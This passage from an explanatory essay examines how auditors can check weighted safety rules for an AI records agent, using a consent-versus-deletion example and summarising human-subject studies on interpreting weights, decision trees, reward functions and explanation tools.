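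Both experiments used hard rules without weights, so they do not measure how well people can audit soft constraints. The rules also governed whole routes through a grid, which are harder to picture than a single deletion, and many participants had no training in logic. A trained auditor would probably do better with the consent rule but would still have to search for exceptions, and weights make that search longer.

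### What weights add to the task

Suppose the records agent chooses the action with the lowest total penalty and has three rules:

- Weight 5: do not delete a record without its owner's consent.
- Weight 3: if a ticket asks for a record's deletion, delete it.
- Weight 3: if nobody has opened a record for five years, delete it.

An auditor wants to know whether the agent can ever delete a record whose owner has refused. The consent rule outweighs each of the other two rules by 5 to 3, so comparing them one at a time suggests that the agent can't. The table shows what happens when the rules act together. The last column is for an agent that samples its actions, as in Markov logic.

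| A ticket asks for deletion | Unopened for five years | Penalty for keeping the record | Action with the lowest penalty | Chance of deletion when sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | Keep | 0.7% |
| Yes | No | 3 | Keep | 12% |
| No | Yes | 3 | Keep | 12% |
| Yes | Yes | 6 | Delete | 73% |

If the consent rule were hard, the auditor could read it and ignore the other two. Those rules might forbid more actions, but they could not permit a deletion that the consent rule forbids. With a soft rule, the auditor has to add up the weights for every combination of conditions. If ten rules of weight 1 favoured deletion, their conditions could combine in 1,024 ways, and in 386 of them the ten rules would outweigh the consent rule.

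The closest evidence on how people cope with such sums comes from experiments about wine, mushrooms and delivery robots, none of which tested safety rules in PSL or Markov logic. In *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), 340 people predicted how a small network would classify wines or mushrooms from six measurements. Some saw a weight for each measurement, some saw a decision tree, and the rest saw a mixture. Another 300 people failed a simple comprehension test and did not take part.

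With these aids in view, people classified mushrooms correctly 66% of the time using weights and 79% using a tree. For wine, weights worked better in some tests. For example, people asked to reverse the network's classification by changing one measurement succeeded 44% of the time with weights and 27% with a tree. Weights are therefore not always harder to use than rules. But in earlier interviews, one participant found it hard to decide when the total was close to the boundary. An auditor needs precision in those cases, such as when a consent rule is outweighed 6 to 5.

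The number of terms also matters. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) found that as a robot's reward function included more features, people understood it less well and had a higher workload.

Even specialists publish weighted sums that permit things they would not want. Researchers who train self-driving cars often use such sums to score each drive. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tested nine published scoring formulas on two simple cases: a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher score. If a formula gave one point per metre and subtracted 100 for a crash, for instance, a car that crashed after 500 metres would score 400 and the parked car would score 0.

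The review examined formulas and did not test whether their designers could read them. One of the nine formulas was for a racing game. Some designers may have kept the penalty low so that the car would learn to drive at all. Still, anyone could have found the problem by calculating two scores and comparing them.

### Tracing one decision

Suppose the agent deletes an old record without consent after receiving a ticket. The trace shows that the consent rule counted 5 against deletion and the other two rules counted 3 each in favour. An auditor can see that the agent would have kept the record without the ticket, or if someone had opened it recently. A network without explicit rules does not provide a trace like this.

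People often make arithmetic mistakes when they calculate a weighted sum themselves. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer who wants to verify a client's risk score and argue that small changes would have altered it. The researchers analysed the answers of 930 people who did similar calculations for models with at most five inputs. With a worksheet for multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results, 64% reached the correct yes-or-no answer, compared with 77% for a decision tree. When one input changed slightly, 62% gave the correct new answer for the weighted sum and 77% for the tree. Guessing would give 50%. A program can do these sums without mistakes, so the results mainly support automating the trace.

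A correct trace may not identify a single cause. Suppose the agent has a fourth rule, also of weight 3, for deleting the records of closed accounts. If all three deletion rules apply, their weights add up to 9. Removing any one leaves 6, which still outweighs consent. The trace shows that any two of the three were enough, but the company has to decide which of them to change.

Seeing how a model works can make its errors harder to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) reports experiments with 3,800 people. Participants predicted the output of a small, clear model more accurately, but seeing the model's workings made them worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake.

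A trace of the rules also can't explain the decisions of a network that learned from them only through a training penalty.

### What software can take over

An auditor can use software to help predict behaviour. In the capture-the-flag experiments, a program could have searched for a route that obeyed the rules but lost the game. Hurley and colleagues used the conditions for winning as a stand-in for human intentions that are hard to write down. Their software only checked the routes that participants had drawn, so it could not reveal an exception that nobody had thought of. The researchers suggest that future tools could find borderline cases automatically and show them to people. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well an auditor with good tools would do.

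For the three weighted rules above, a program can list every situation in which the consent rule loses. There is only one: no consent, a ticket, and five years without use. With ten deletion rules of weight 1, the list would have 386 entries, which the program can shorten to "any six of these ten". The program can also check whether the weights against the consent rule could ever add up to 5 or more. If each ticket counts separately, this check requires a limit on the number of tickets.

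Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, tested a related tool on 99 people. Each participant received a list of dollar costs for a delivery robot's travel time, expected collisions and intrusion on people in the building. They had to decide whether the robot's proposed route was the best one at those costs. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. About half the participants also saw alternatives the tool had calculated, such as a route that would save five minutes but add 0.4 expected collisions.

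The tool raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 3.8. The statistical model that Sukkerd and colleagues fitted to the answers implies these chances for a typical participant and question:

| Robot's priorities | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's price list | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the price list | 44% | 75% |

This experiment comes closest to an audit of a weighted safety rule, because one of the weights was for collisions. Without the tool, people did no better than guessing when the robot's priorities were wrong, and they were about as confident as when its priorities were right. They could use a calculator, so the arithmetic was probably not the main difficulty. They also had to know which other routes were possible, which the tool showed them. People who used the tool would still miss about one in four cases in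 which the robot's priorities were wrong.

A person still has to judge the situations that a program lists. An auditor might accept that a court order outweighs the consent rule but not that a ticket for an old record does. Software can make this distinction only if someone has written it as another rule. It also won't detect an error in the consent field.

A bias towards approval could affect how people read the list, too. Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, instead of whether a particular one is. An auditing firm could also plant known faults in the list and count how many its staff find.

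All of these tools need the complete set of rules and weights. If a company publishes a hard consent rule and keeps its other rules secret, an outsider can still rely on the published rule, as long as the system enforces it. But if the rules are soft and the company publishes only those about consent and tickets, the outsider will wrongly conclude that one ticket can never lead to a deletion without consent. Even researchers often leave out such details. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied most closely, only one fully described its scoring formula and related settings, so they had to ask the authors about the other nine.
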